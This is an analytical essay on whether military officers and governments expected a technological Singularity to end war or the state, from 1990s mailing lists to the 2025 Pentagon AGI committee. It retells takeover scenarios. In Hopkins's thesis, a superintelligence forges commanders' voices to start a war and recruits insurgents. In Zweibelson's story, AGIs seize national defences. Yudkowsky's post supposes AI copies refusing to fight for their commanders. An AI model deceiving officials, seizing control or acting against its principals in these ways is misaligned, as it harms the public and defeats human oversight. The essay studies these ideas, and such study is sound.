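In April 2000 the Extropians discussed a collection of papers on the military in 2025, which American military academies had prepared in 1995 and 1996. Stirling Westrup, who had found the collection, saw no particular mention of the Singularity in it (Westrup 2000, *The military in 2025*). But he reported that it included the possibility that organised human aggression would be obsolete by 2025, which he called "an astounding admission for military academies to make".

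If officers had written this calmly, it would be some evidence for the end-of-war reply. The dates and the description fit *Air Force 2025*, a study ordered by the Air Force chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman. More than 200 students and teachers at the service's colleges produced 41 papers for it, with over 3,300 pages in total. The remark may be somewhere in those pages, but the main findings suggest the opposite. Air University's *2025 Executive Summary* (1996) says that the world of 2025, whatever form it took, was unlikely to be more benign than the world of 1996.

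The participants did expect states to become weaker. They thought there would be more states and each would matter less, as power passed to bodies both larger and smaller than the state. In one of their imagined futures, Zaibatsu, multinational corporations run world affairs and use armed forces mainly as security guards. The American military's main problem there would be to "maintain relevance and competence" in a fairly peaceful world. In another, Digital Cacophony, technology gives individuals so much power that national loyalties give way to a scramble for wealth.

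These officers therefore accepted something like premise 3, at least as an exercise. They recommended what they thought the Air Force would need in all of these futures, including space lasers, uncrewed aircraft and a worldwide information system, and did not propose slowing the technology down. The exercise was not official policy or quite a forecast, and the team had deliberately chosen difficult worlds. In *Air Force 2025*, an article in the Air Force Association's Air & Space Forces Magazine, Colonel Engelbrecht, one of the exercise's leaders, said that the futures were possible but not the most likely ones.

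One contributor, Grant Hammond, argued in *Paths to Extinction* (1996) that unless current trends changed, the US Air Force would cease to exist as a separate service by 2025 or soon afterwards. He started from the principle that the basic purpose of every organisation is "to survive and prosper". He listed six outside causes and six that the service might bring on itself. The Army and Navy could use missiles to take over its missions, its aircraft could become too expensive to risk, and a new Space Force could replace it in orbit. He wrote that technology might prove the service's "death knell" and that its pilots might become obsolete, as armoured knights had.

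Hammond was a civilian academic, but he was writing for the chief of staff, and his paper is a clear example of someone inside a military institution who foresaw its end and wanted to prevent it. This fits premises 3 and 4 on the scale of one service. He proposed explaining the value of air and space power to politicians and the public, and adapting faster. He wanted more advanced technology for the Air Force rather than less for everyone. The United States did create a separate Space Force in 2019, but placed it in the same department as the Air Force, and both still exist.

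In the same thread, the Australian writer Damien Broderick (2000) reported that the Royal Australian Air Force had hired Toffler Associates, a firm of futurists, for a similar study, and that he had been interviewed for it about the Singularity. After a quick look at the air force's website, he concluded that his views had been "dismissed or disappeared". Steve Pruitt (2000) was more impressed by the US military, which he thought seemed to be preparing for "singularity-enabled warfare". He described a plan to give every soldier live information from a network of sensors. This was an ordinary improvement in weapons and communications, with people still doing the fighting.

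A year later Spike Jones told the list that generals were struggling with an idea very close to the Singularity and that they "grok" it, or understand it deeply. When another member objected that the military also had plenty of idiots, Jones (2001), in *sim general*, partly agreed. He believed that the war college simulated almost everything imaginable, but doubted that it simulated a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes very quickly from modest to overwhelming ability by improving itself. He suggested that Yudkowsky's colleagues might make a career of advising the college, if there was any logical way to deal with such an event.

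Jones's account is second-hand, but it is useful for premise 3 because he distinguished recognizing that technology is changing fast from foreseeing a machine that would leave the military nothing to prepare for. The generals he described recognized the change and worried about preparing for new kinds of war while staying ready for old ones.

### What soldiers would want from a machine

By then Yudkowsky had helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research charity, and had started SL4, a mailing list for people who already took the Singularity seriously. In March 2001 its members discussed military uses of AI. Jimmy Wales, who had just helped launch Wikipedia, thought cheap computing would transform weapons and imagined a machine gun that timed its own shots to hit enemies and miss friends.

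In *Military applications of SI*, James Rogers (2001) pointed out that technology good enough for Wales's machines would also change everything else, making current military doctrine "largely obsolete", and perhaps the idea of military conflict too. One could not, therefore, work out who would win by adding a superintelligence to an otherwise familiar war.

This is the closest the SL4 exchanges come to the first half of the end-of-war reply, but Rogers did not suggest that soldiers would welcome the change, and he expected very little of it for the foreseeable future. He wrote that the most advanced American weapons under test ran on old, slow processors because the real limits were the strength of materials and the speed of moving parts. He also thought machines could not reliably tell a civilian from a fighter who had just hidden his gun. Computers would keep evaluating data and giving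 advice, he expected, and "Humans will still pull the trigger". He underestimated what better software would do. By the mid-2020s, both sides in Ukraine were using cheap drones that could steer themselves to a target after losing contact with their pilots.

In June 2002 the list considered whether the military could safely build what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a machine that wants to do good and can correct its makers' moral mistakes as it matures. In *Military Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2002) admitted he would have liked to answer no, but he could find no reason why fighting would damage such a machine, provided its makers honestly believed in what they told it to do. He thought a machine that had fought in an unjust war should, once mature, say "Oops" and get over it.

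Yudkowsky worried instead that commanders might want "a docile tool" and, in making one, would cripple the part of the AI that was supposed to keep it good. If an AI sold for targeting advertisements refused to promote cigarettes, he wrote, his institute would refund the customer and hold an enormous celebration, because the AI had begun to reason morally for itself. A military project whose AI refused to fight a certain war would probably treat the refusal as a fault and correct it. He added that a business might do the same.

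He also described how AI could end a war. He strongly suspected that if two opposing armies used copies of the same Friendly AI, and the copies could talk to each other, at least one would stop fighting. He based this on Hanson's argument that honest, fully rational people who share their opinions should not go on disagreeing about the facts. Two copies with the same values would compare what they knew and reach the same conclusion about which side was right.

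A general could prevent this by cutting the line between them, and Yudkowsky expected commanders to want weapons that obeyed. His post is therefore evidence, or at least a prediction, against the end-of-war reply. He thought a machine might bring peace and that the officers in charge would see this as a malfunction, though he gave no example of an officer who had reacted this way. He also admitted that he was an outsider and didn't know whether anyone could explain the difference between a mind and a tool to a general.

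Others expected the Singularity to cause a war. *Cosmists vs Terrans, WW III* (Hales, April 2002) drew attention to Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who feared a world war between "Cosmists", who would want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would want to stop them. Hales himself preferred to avoid the war. In de Garis's forecast, people are divided by opinion rather than by country, so officials could join either side regardless of their jobs.

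### Hibbard against Yudkowsky

The longest argument on SL4 about governments took place in May 2003. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought only an elected government could make the Singularity safe, while Yudkowsky thought government involvement would probably be fatal.

Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, considered three policies. He thought a ban on AI was technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people would want the wealth and would not agree on where to stop. Leaving AI unregulated was "politically impossible". He argued that books and films had taught the public to fear intelligent machines, so when real ones began to surprise people, frightened voters would lead politicians to regulate AI, as they had nuclear power. He considered the third policy, regulation, the best of a bad set of choices.

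Hibbard's prediction depended on timing. He expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, since a machine would need long experience to use its intelligence well. He conceded that if the change was too fast for governments to react, there would be no point in worrying about regulation. But he thought that, given time, the American government might set up its own project to build safe AI, like the Manhattan Project. He could imagine a budget on the scale of the country's defence spending, then about $400 billion a year.

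Yudkowsky replied by asking for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said no supporter of regulation had yet managed to name one. In response, Hibbard proposed that any machine that could learn and ran above a set speed, which he guessed should be about a thousand trillion operations per second, must have human happiness as its only initial goal. Experts would train it to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language.

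He suggested several ways to enforce the rule:

- Only the government's own project, or in a milder version licensed projects with resident inspectors, could build learning machines above the threshold.
- Powerful chips would detect when someone had linked too many of them together, and would stop working without a certificate.
- Police would recruit informers among AI designers, whose feuds would help.
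- Treaties would forbid military use of such machines, and an international body would coordinate inspections.

The threshold is now outdated. A single Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, can do roughly a thousand trillion simple operations per second of the kind AI systems use. The goal was a worse problem. Yudkowsky later objected that a machine built to produce smiles might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. A government that enforced Hibbard's rule would have required developers to make that mistake.

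Yudkowsky's immediate reply, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), was that Congress could not understand how little it knew, "which is what makes it dangerous". He argued that democracy gave people an illusion of infallibility, which left them without the humility to face the Singularity and survive. Hibbard had already answered a cruder form of this objection by pointing out that the scientists of the Manhattan Project were government employees. But those scientists knew how to test whether a bomb worked, whereas nobody in 2003 could test whether a superintelligence would be safe.

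Neither man argued that officials would try to save the state. In Hibbard's forecast, officials act because voters are afraid and end up building the technology themselves, which makes it a democratic version of the ownership reply. He wrote that enforcement would be necessary only until the Singularity, after which it would be the AIs' worry. He was therefore asking a government to build something that would take over part of its work, and he did not consider whether the government might object. A supporter of the end-of-state claim would call this the most important question about his plan.

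He came closer to the claim near the end of the same message. He warned that if an AI grew quickly but did not "instantly eliminate human governments", the public might panic and governments might react defensively, in "a sort of 'national security war over AI'". In this scenario governments foresee a threat and resist it, but they are fighting a machine that already exists, and they could be defending their citizens as much as themselves. Hibbard mentioned the war as one of many scenarios that nobody could work out in advance.

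### Whether governments would notice in time

Yudkowsky wanted everyone to use a particular kind of AI design but had no faith in governments to require it. In May 2006, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked how Yudkowsky would enforce the design without them, and whether he intended his institute to build AI before anyone else and "take over the world before governments have time to react".

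Anyone running a project with that aim would have to hope that premise 3 was false, because their best protection would be that officials did not take the project seriously. No government would willingly let a private group take over the world. If officials understood the project and believed it could succeed, they would have an ordinary security reason to stop it, whatever they thought about the future of the state as an institution.

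People in the US government and military had several chances to hear about the Singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, wrote in 2005 that he was one of five members of a US Army science advisory group. In 2009 Singularity University, which he co-founded to teach executives and students about fast-moving technologies, opened on the grounds of a NASA research centre in California. In February 2011 *Time* put the Singularity on its cover.

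The Army would have been unlikely to take advice from Kurzweil, the Singularity's leading advocate, and NASA unlikely to rent him rooms, if they had seen the idea as a threat to the state. Their dealings with him are still poor evidence against the end-of-state claim, which is about what would happen after the research succeeded. In 2011 no AI system could do most of the intellectual work of a clerk, let alone a general, and an official could be friendly to Kurzweil without believing his forecasts.

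## 2009 to 2026: what officers and strategists have written about the Singularity

### Chalmers at West Point

David Chalmers spoke about the Singularity at a conference in New York in 2009 and later at West Point, where the US Army trains many of its officers. A footnote in Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, reprinted in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, describes the West Point discussion. The cadets and staff considered whether the armed forces or another part of the American government might try to prevent human-level AI, or the smarter AI that Chalmers calls AI+, because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. They agreed that the government would not, since prevention "would only increase the chances" of a foreign power creating it first. Chalmers added that an arms race might begin once governments grasped the consequences of an intelligence explosion. By the soldiers'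 reasoning, AI+ would pose risks to the American government even if America built it, but the risks would be far greater if China did.

This is the most direct answer soldiers are known to have given, and it contradicts the end-of-state claim's conclusion that officials would resist the research. But the evidence is thin, because Chalmers does not say how many people took part or how senior they were. They were predicting what their government would do, which may differ from what they wanted it to do. They were also discussing danger in general, and the footnote does not mention anyone asking what they would do if an American success left the United States with no need for an army or a government.

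Researchers have since surveyed West Point cadets more carefully, but on a narrower subject. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) examines whether people trust a machine's advice too much or too little. It compares 236 cadets, who took part in an experiment in May 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. It finds some evidence that the cadets judged the benefits and risks of AI better than civilians of similar age and education. This doesn't show how an officer would feel about being replaced by AI.

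### Why an intelligence explosion invites a race

In April 2011 Carl Shulman, of the institute that Yudkowsky had helped found, and Stuart Armstrong, of the company InhibOx, gave reasons to expect the race that Chalmers had mentioned. They argued that in an intelligence explosion, a state only a few months behind its rival might be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely even if it had nuclear weapons. They did not think better drones would cause the race, because a state slightly behind in drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack.

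They thought a lead of months or years was plausible because the first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The gaps might have been longer, but Soviet spies had penetrated the American project and British scientists had worked on it.

Shulman and Armstrong also thought that developing AI could be dangerous in a way that developing the bomb was not. Some Manhattan Project scientists had wondered whether a test might set fire to the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely improbable. History therefore offers little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a larger catastrophe. An AI accident could threaten everyone, while the benefits of coming first would go mainly to the winner. A project could gain speed by running its AI faster or in more copies, but people could not then supervise it closely. Shulman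 and Armstrong expected the competitors who worried least about such risks to take the lead.

All states would therefore gain more from an agreement to slow down than they do from nuclear treaties. Shulman and Armstrong thought such an agreement would be harder to enforce, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which makes it easier to hide than bomb-making, and because a government that cheated successfully might become too strong for the others to punish. The second reason still holds, but the first is weaker now that the leading AI systems need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

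*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the political result in terms from international relations, where "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy, and every other government would then lose the final say over its own affairs. The paper also warns that people could lose control of AI during an arms race, and then the winning government would lose the final say too.

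### When a government would choose to race

A simple calculation shows what the end-of-state claim would change about this race. The numbers are invented.

Suppose that a race ends in catastrophe with probability *r* = 0.05, and that the state values catastrophe at −100. If there is no catastrophe, the state wins with probability *w* = 0.6, which is worth *W* = 10, and otherwise loses to its rival, which is worth −10. The value of racing is then

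(1 − *r*) × [*wW* + (1 − *w*) × (−10)] + *r* × (−100) = 0.95 × (6 − 4) − 5 = −3.1.

If the state abstains, the rival builds the machine anyway with probability *q*, at the same risk of catastrophe. If the rival holds back too, nothing changes, which is worth 0. The value of abstaining is

*q* × [0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−100)] = −14.5*q*.

The state would prefer that nobody build the machine. But if it thinks its rival is 90 percent likely to build it, abstaining is worth about −13, so the state races. It abstains only if it puts that probability, *q*, below about 0.21. The soldiers at West Point reasoned in much the same way.

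If winning would also end the state, and officials consider this as bad as losing, then *W* = −10 and racing is worth −14.5. Abstaining is then better for any *q* below 1, even if officials are 99 percent sure that the rival will build the machine.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Value of racing | The state races if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.1 | 0.21 |
| 0 | −8.8 | 0.61 |
| −10 | −14.5 | it never does |

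The claim therefore requires officials to think that being replaced by their own machine would be nearly as bad as defeat. With *q* at 0.9, the state keeps racing until *W* falls below about −7.5. Generals who expected to lose their jobs but keep their country would still race, and so might politicians who would rather hand power to a machine built at home than to a foreign army. Premise 4, that officials value their institution above whatever would replace it, is too weak by itself to show that they would stop.

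The risk of catastrophe makes little difference in this example. With *q* at 0.9 and *W* back at 10, the state keeps racing until the risk passes 52 percent, because the rival would probably run the same risk anyway. This result depends on the assumption that a rival working alone is as likely to cause a catastrophe as two states racing, which Shulman and Armstrong would reject. If a lone rival's risk stayed at 5 percent while a race raised the risk above about 15 percent, the state would do better to abstain. The soldiers, at least as Chalmers reports their reasoning, did not consider that racing could itself raise the risk.

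A government can also try to lower *q*, by treaty or by force. One that expected victory to destroy it would have every reason to do so, since each reduction in *q* would improve its position. The economist James Miller imagined the use of force in his book *Singularity Rising*, and posted the passage in reply to *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. In one scenario, an American president orders a strike on China with a thousand hydrogen bombs after hearing that a Chinese AI would have a 20 percent chance of wiping out mankind. The president wants to save the human species, not the state, and is confident that an American machine, built slowly, would be safe. The later proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on sabotage instead.

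### A colonel and two majors

Several officers have since written about superintelligence at length. Their papers are personal views, not doctrine, which is the official guidance on how armed forces fight.

Patrick Sullivan, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army War College's class of 2017, argued in the college's online journal, War Room, that superintelligent AI is realistic, that nobody will be able to limit it, and that it could destroy humanity as well as the United States. He expected companies to develop it, not the armed forces or their suppliers, and thought the companies' main interests differed from the state's. They operate across borders and answer to shareholders, and their products let individuals organise in ways that only states once could. He thought it highly unlikely that the United States could suppress the basic technology or steer research away from superintelligence.

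Sullivan was right about who would lead the research, but his argument that nobody could control the result is weaker. He called the hope of control a logical fallacy, partly because the Singularity is by definition an unintended event, but that definition doesn't determine what engineers will be able to do. Still, he was a serving officer who foresaw states losing power to the makers of AI, which is close to premise 3, that officials will see their replacement coming. He asked for a strategy to define the risks, control the uses of AI as far as possible, and prepare for a hostile machine. He justified it as necessary to defend American "life, liberty, and property" and did not mention the future of the Army.

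The Canadian major Andrew Grieve did predict an end to war. Grieve (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a student paper for the Canadian Forces College, described how it would come about:

1. Automation makes many workers redundant and widens inequality, which causes unrest within countries. It also upsets the balance of power between countries, because some depend more than others on the industries that machines take over.
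2. Armed forces adopt weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. These react faster than soldiers, never tire, and keep working when the enemy jams their radio links.
3. The success of such weapons convinces governments that AI decides wars, and they compete to build a superintelligence.
4. Whoever has one switches it on before an enemy can do the same, and it removes all possible opposition.

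Grieve thought that even a government with no wish to rule the world would have to join in to protect itself. He expected governments to watch promising projects, try to acquire them, and destroy foreign ones if necessary. He claimed to know only that nobody would be left to fight the machine, not whether it would obey its makers or kill everyone.

The first of the four steps matters least. Grieve relied on an estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk within a decade or two, but Shulman and Armstrong had explained how states could end up racing without mass unemployment. In Grieve's account, hard times mainly make governments too suspicious of one another to cooperate.

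Grieve wrote about the end of conflict, but his argument gives little support to the end-of-war reply. A general could accept all of it and still dread the result. In his account, people build the machine out of fear, not for the sake of peace. He compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off.

### Hopkins and the private superintelligence

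In *Singularity Race*, a master's thesis at the US Army Command and General Staff College, Major Kyle Hopkins (2022) imagined in detail how the United States might fall to a superintelligence. He began with four possible futures, which differ in how hostile the great powers are and how far they cooperate on AI research.

| | Much cooperation on AI | Little cooperation on AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild rivalry** | Technocracy: states trust each other and share the benefits | Singularity Race: states work together on other problems, but each takes over its own country's AI research |
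| **Strong rivalry** | Parity Cold War: both sides have superintelligence, so neither dares to fight openly | Enhanced Conflict: each side uses its AI to attack the other's |

The Singularity Race is the most interesting of these because Hopkins set it among states on fairly good terms. They race because the first to develop superintelligence could dominate the world permanently. If he is right, better diplomacy on other subjects would not be enough to prevent a race.

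For his main scenario, Hopkins chose a middle course in which a company reaches the Singularity first and its very rich owner sets out to replace the United States as the leading power. Hopkins did not think this required a state's resources. Elon Musk had just offered $44 billion for Twitter, more than the annual output of over half the world's countries. In the story, set in 2040, the machine calls a Chinese general and an American admiral at night, imitating the voices of superiors they know, and its false warnings set the two forces against each other. While the armed forces are away fighting, it recruits Americans through a messaging app, where a fake senator tells them to save the Constitution by seizing government buildings. Finally, the owner introduces the machine to the United Nations, where it tells the ambassadors that human leaders cannot be trusted.

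Hopkins estimated the size of this rebellion from an opinion poll in which 7 percent of Americans said they believed an extreme conspiracy theory. After subtracting the margin of error, he counted more than 11 million people who might be open to recruitment. A tenth of them would outnumber the country's roughly 700,000 full-time police. But telling a pollster that you believe a theory is very different from joining an armed attack, so the figure shows little about how many people would fight.

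The owner in this story destroys the government's monopoly on force by giving orders to its soldiers and citizens rather than raising an army. Hopkins assumed that the machine has no motives and serves whoever controls it, as Good's docile machine would. He noted that if this assumption was wrong, the owner could lose control too, most likely when letting the machine use robots to improve its own hardware. The story therefore shares the ownership reply's assumption that someone can own a superintelligence, but the state cannot control the owner.

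His recommendations were moderate. He wanted governments to regulate the use and sale of AGI before anyone built it, but did not propose stopping AI research. He also wanted more research on developing AGI jointly with rival countries, and suggested studying how commanders could give orders if an enemy could forge any message and what would happen if a country cut itself off from the internet. He warned that the Army's growing reliance on networks and automatic systems made it easier to attack, but conceded that armies that held back might lose to others in the meantime.

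### Zweibelson's last war

Ben Zweibelson, a retired Army infantry officer who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, has written more than these officers about whether AI could end war. Marine Corps University Press published his articles with the usual notice that the views are the author's.

In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) asked what would happen to war if an AI became what Bostrom calls a singleton, with the final say over the whole world. If it could settle every dispute, people would no longer need organised violence, and war might become obsolete. But one country's AI might attack other countries' projects before they were finished, or frightened people might start a nuclear war to stop it. Zweibelson thought human strategists could not predict which of these would happen. They might not even be able to tell afterwards, just as ants in a museum do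 not know they are no longer in the wild.

Zweibelson called an alliance to prevent superintelligent machines the most far-fetched possibility, because he saw little precedent for societies banning promising technologies. This is somewhat too gloomy, since most governments have banned biological and chemical weapons by treaty, although few would think they could do without superintelligence. He feared that a nation might conclude that the only realistic goal was to build it first.

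Zweibelson also described how other officers react to such ideas. In 2023 he wrote that killer robots "get chuckles from the military audience", which then moves on to more immediate concerns. If that reaction was typical, most officers did not take the idea of a Singularity seriously enough to form a view on whether it would end the state. He may have exaggerated the resistance to unfamiliar ideas, since his job is to promote them.

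In 2023 Zweibelson thought that such a machine was decades away, possibly nine decades. But in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), published in February, he expected AGI within a decade or sooner and called 2027 to 2030 the crucial period.

The newer article introduces the term "techno-eschatology". Eschatology is the study of last things, and Zweibelson took the idea from Anatol Rapoport, a theorist of games and conflict. Rapoport had observed that some people see history as moving towards a final battle that will end war. Some religious believers expect this of Judgement Day, and some Marxists of the workers' revolution. Zweibelson gave the same role to AGI, writing that it "may end war through the use of war in some final application".

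He illustrated this with a story in which, by 2030, the United States and China each have an AGI under orders not to harm people. The American machine persuades its government to give it control of the country's defences, and within twelve hours the Chinese machine decides that an attack is almost certain. They destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, and people survive with seventeenth-century tools, unsure who won. Elsewhere he described a war with no visible fighting, in which a machine so confuses people about what is real that soldiers never leave their barracks.

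Zweibelson expected people to disappear from the battlefield in the 2030s or 2040s, and cited a prediction that AI would bring a "wholesale replacement" of existing armed forces. He still wanted research to continue, and wanted the United States and its allies to reach AGI first, preferably one or two years ahead of China, so that they would have time to slow down before the most dangerous stage. In the meantime, he thought they should guard their laboratories and restrict exports of advanced chips. He also warned that a country about to lose the race might consider a nuclear first strike, because its rival would be vulnerable only until its AGI was ready.

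One of his questions raises a problem for the ownership reply. He asked how governments that refuse to let AGI run their armed forces will compete with those that agree. Governments that all started out as owners might then give up control one after another to avoid falling behind. He had similarly written in 2023 that in a race for a singleton, people would hand over control to the machine whether they meant to or not.

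Much of this literature depends on the same few civilian authors. Grieve relied on Bostrom and Kurzweil, Hopkins cited Vinge and Yudkowsky, and Zweibelson used Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The officers therefore provide little independent evidence that a Singularity would end war or the state, but they do show how some military readers react to the idea. They want to prepare for a Singularity, and several want their own side to win, but none asks for a ban to protect the military profession.

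### The battlefield singularity

Military writers also use "singularity" in a narrower sense. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) examined how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, was thinking about AI. According to CNAS (2017), the American think tank that published the report, some PLA thinkers expected a point at which human minds could no longer keep up with the speed of decisions in combat. CNAS thought the PLA might be more willing than others to take people "out of the loop" to gain an advantage, although the PLA was probably also concerned about control.

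Americans have written about the same possibility. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) credits the phrase "battlefield singularity" to Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes how AI could change tactics so much that people are unable to follow the fighting. In an interview with the podcast host Rodriguez, he argued that armed forces do not necessarily want to remove people from decisions but may feel they have to. An army that waits for human approval may lose to an enemy whose machines decide badly but much faster.

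A battlefield singularity requires machines that are faster than soldiers at fighting, but they need not be better than people at everything else. A government could go through one and still collect taxes, run courts and decide whether to go to war. It might struggle to stop a war its machines were fighting, which would weaken its control of force. But the government would still be needed, so officers who write about a battlefield singularity are not predicting the end of the state, even when they expect to lose their own place in combat.

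*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) found that Chinese writers described a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomous weapons. On 21 January 2025, the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, ran a full-page article on AGI by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu, a former major general, designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. *PLA Daily Translation* gives an English version. Editors check the newspaper's contents against military and party positions, so the article has more official standing than an American student's thesis, although it too is a discussion piece and not doctrine.

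Rong and Hu asked whether AGI would make war disappear, and began with the argument that it might. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars start because governments misjudge each other's strength or will. A machine that judged both accurately would prevent many of these mistakes, so some scholars have suggested that war would become rarer or end.

They disagreed for several reasons. Some wars do not start from a mistake, and no machine can remove all uncertainty. AGI would also add uncertainty, because people have no experience of using it and cannot see how it reaches its conclusions. Leaders with excellent predictions might become overconfident and gamble. AGI would favour the attacker, so the best defence might be to strike first, which would make war more likely. AGI would also spread more easily than nuclear weapons, and countries that were behind might send unfinished systems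 into battle.

This is the clearest reply to the end-of-war argument from anyone in a major army. But Rong and Hu were discussing a machine roughly equal to people, and most of their reasons assume that several countries have one, so they apply much less to a single superintelligence that no country could resist. They came close to discussing that case when they asked whether people could control a machine that had surpassed them, but they left the question open.

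They also thought that fighting between machines, with no people on the battlefield, would still be war, because one side would still be forcing the other to submit. They advised readers to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously and to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy that had it. In a note after the article, the editor called technological development unstoppable. The translator found no visible follow-up to the larger worries in the article, since Chinese military writers moved on in 2025 and 2026 to practical matters such as buying and installing AI systems.

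The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that another *PLA Daily* article from about the same time favoured a system in which people plan and AI executes. Machines would analyse data and suggest actions, but commanders would make the final decisions, because a machine cannot reflect on what it has done or take responsibility for it. This seems at odds with the suggestion in 2017 that the PLA might be readier than others to remove people from the loop. The reasons are good, but the arrangement also suits commanders, who would keep the most important part of their work, and presumably the Communist Party, which would keep control of the army through the officers who made its decisions.

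## 2023 to 2026: how governments have treated superintelligence as a contest between states

Officers' essays are personal opinions, but governments show what they fear by what they fund and restrict and which agreements they sign. If officials thought their own country's superintelligence would end their state, they would hold back their own researchers and press rivals to do the same. If they feared only a rival's superintelligence, they would speed up their own research and try to slow the rival's.

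Between 2023 and 2026, American officials mostly treated superintelligence as a contest between states, though less consistently than people who believed their country's survival was at stake would have. Chinese officials talked more about keeping AI under control, but they also competed. Neither government has publicly treated success by its own researchers as a threat to its existence.

### The call for a new Manhattan Project

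In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States establish a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the commission described AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority rating, so that suppliers would have to fill the project's orders first.

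A machine that literally fit this description could do the work of the commission, the Pentagon and Congress, but the recommendation does not discuss that possibility. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. His remark, like the ownership reply, treats AGI as something a country has and uses.

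*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that an American project to build superintelligence would provoke the conflict it was supposed to win. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper described a compound in the American desert, full of chips and leading researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese citizens. Satellites could easily spot it, and an enemy could attack it. China would have reason not to wait, because it would face American domination if the project succeeded and might be destroyed along with everyone else if the Americans lost control.

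Congress created a committee instead. President Trump invoked the Manhattan Project when he ordered the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but that programme's purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a state takeover

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted that the government would step in whether or not anyone recommended it, and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought that superintelligence would decide wars, that no start-up could protect its secrets from Chinese spies, and that once people understood such a weapon, nobody would accept a private company controlling it. He compared leaving the work to a start-up with developing the atomic bomb by "letting Uber just improvise". He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily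 and work for the government as defence contractors do, so it would not need to seize them.

Aschenbrenner forecasts that officials will see what is coming, though late, and will take possession of it rather than resist it. His deadline has not passed, but in December 2026 private companies still owned and ran the leading American systems. In May of that year, Senator Elissa Slotkin told Pentagon officials that they had to make sure the country won, "even though you do not control the things that go on" inside the companies (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

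Aschenbrenner also argued that a large American lead would make the work safer, since the United States could use part of that lead to make sure the machine does what people want. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two other scholars point out that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. It also assumes that Washington could then either frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses, and that it would still want a safety regime once it no longer needed one. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States, even if it removed the danger of a foreign one.

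### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has assigned the question of AGI to a committee that includes the officers whom the end-of-state claim is about. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, required the secretary of defence to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a similar committee in July 2025, in a bill entitled *To require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025).

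Its members must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI;
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and how to defend against their use of it;
- study how it would affect commanders, including whether people could still override it.

The last duty comes closest to the claim that a Singularity would end the state. Congress wants "appropriate human decision making" preserved, but only "to the extent practical", so it has at least considered that commanders might lose some authority. No duty covers the possibility that AGI would leave the armed forces with nothing to do. Congress assumed that the Pentagon would adopt the technology and asked how it should do so.

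Senator Jim Banks set out what he wanted from the committee in a letter of 3 March 2026, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy* (2026). He asked whether AI that improves itself could give one side an enduring lead, and whether Chinese leaders were aiming for this. He also asked how China might sabotage American AI projects, and whether the United States could detect Chinese work in secret data centres. Banks evidently knew of the idea of an intelligence explosion and took it seriously enough to ask for a briefing, and he saw it as a contest that China might win.

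Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by 30 June showing that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met, though the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it may have met no more than three or four times by the time its report is due on 31 January 2027. *The NDAA* warns that busy members could hand the work to subordinates and treat it as a formality. They would presumably not do so if they thought they were studying the possible end of their institution.

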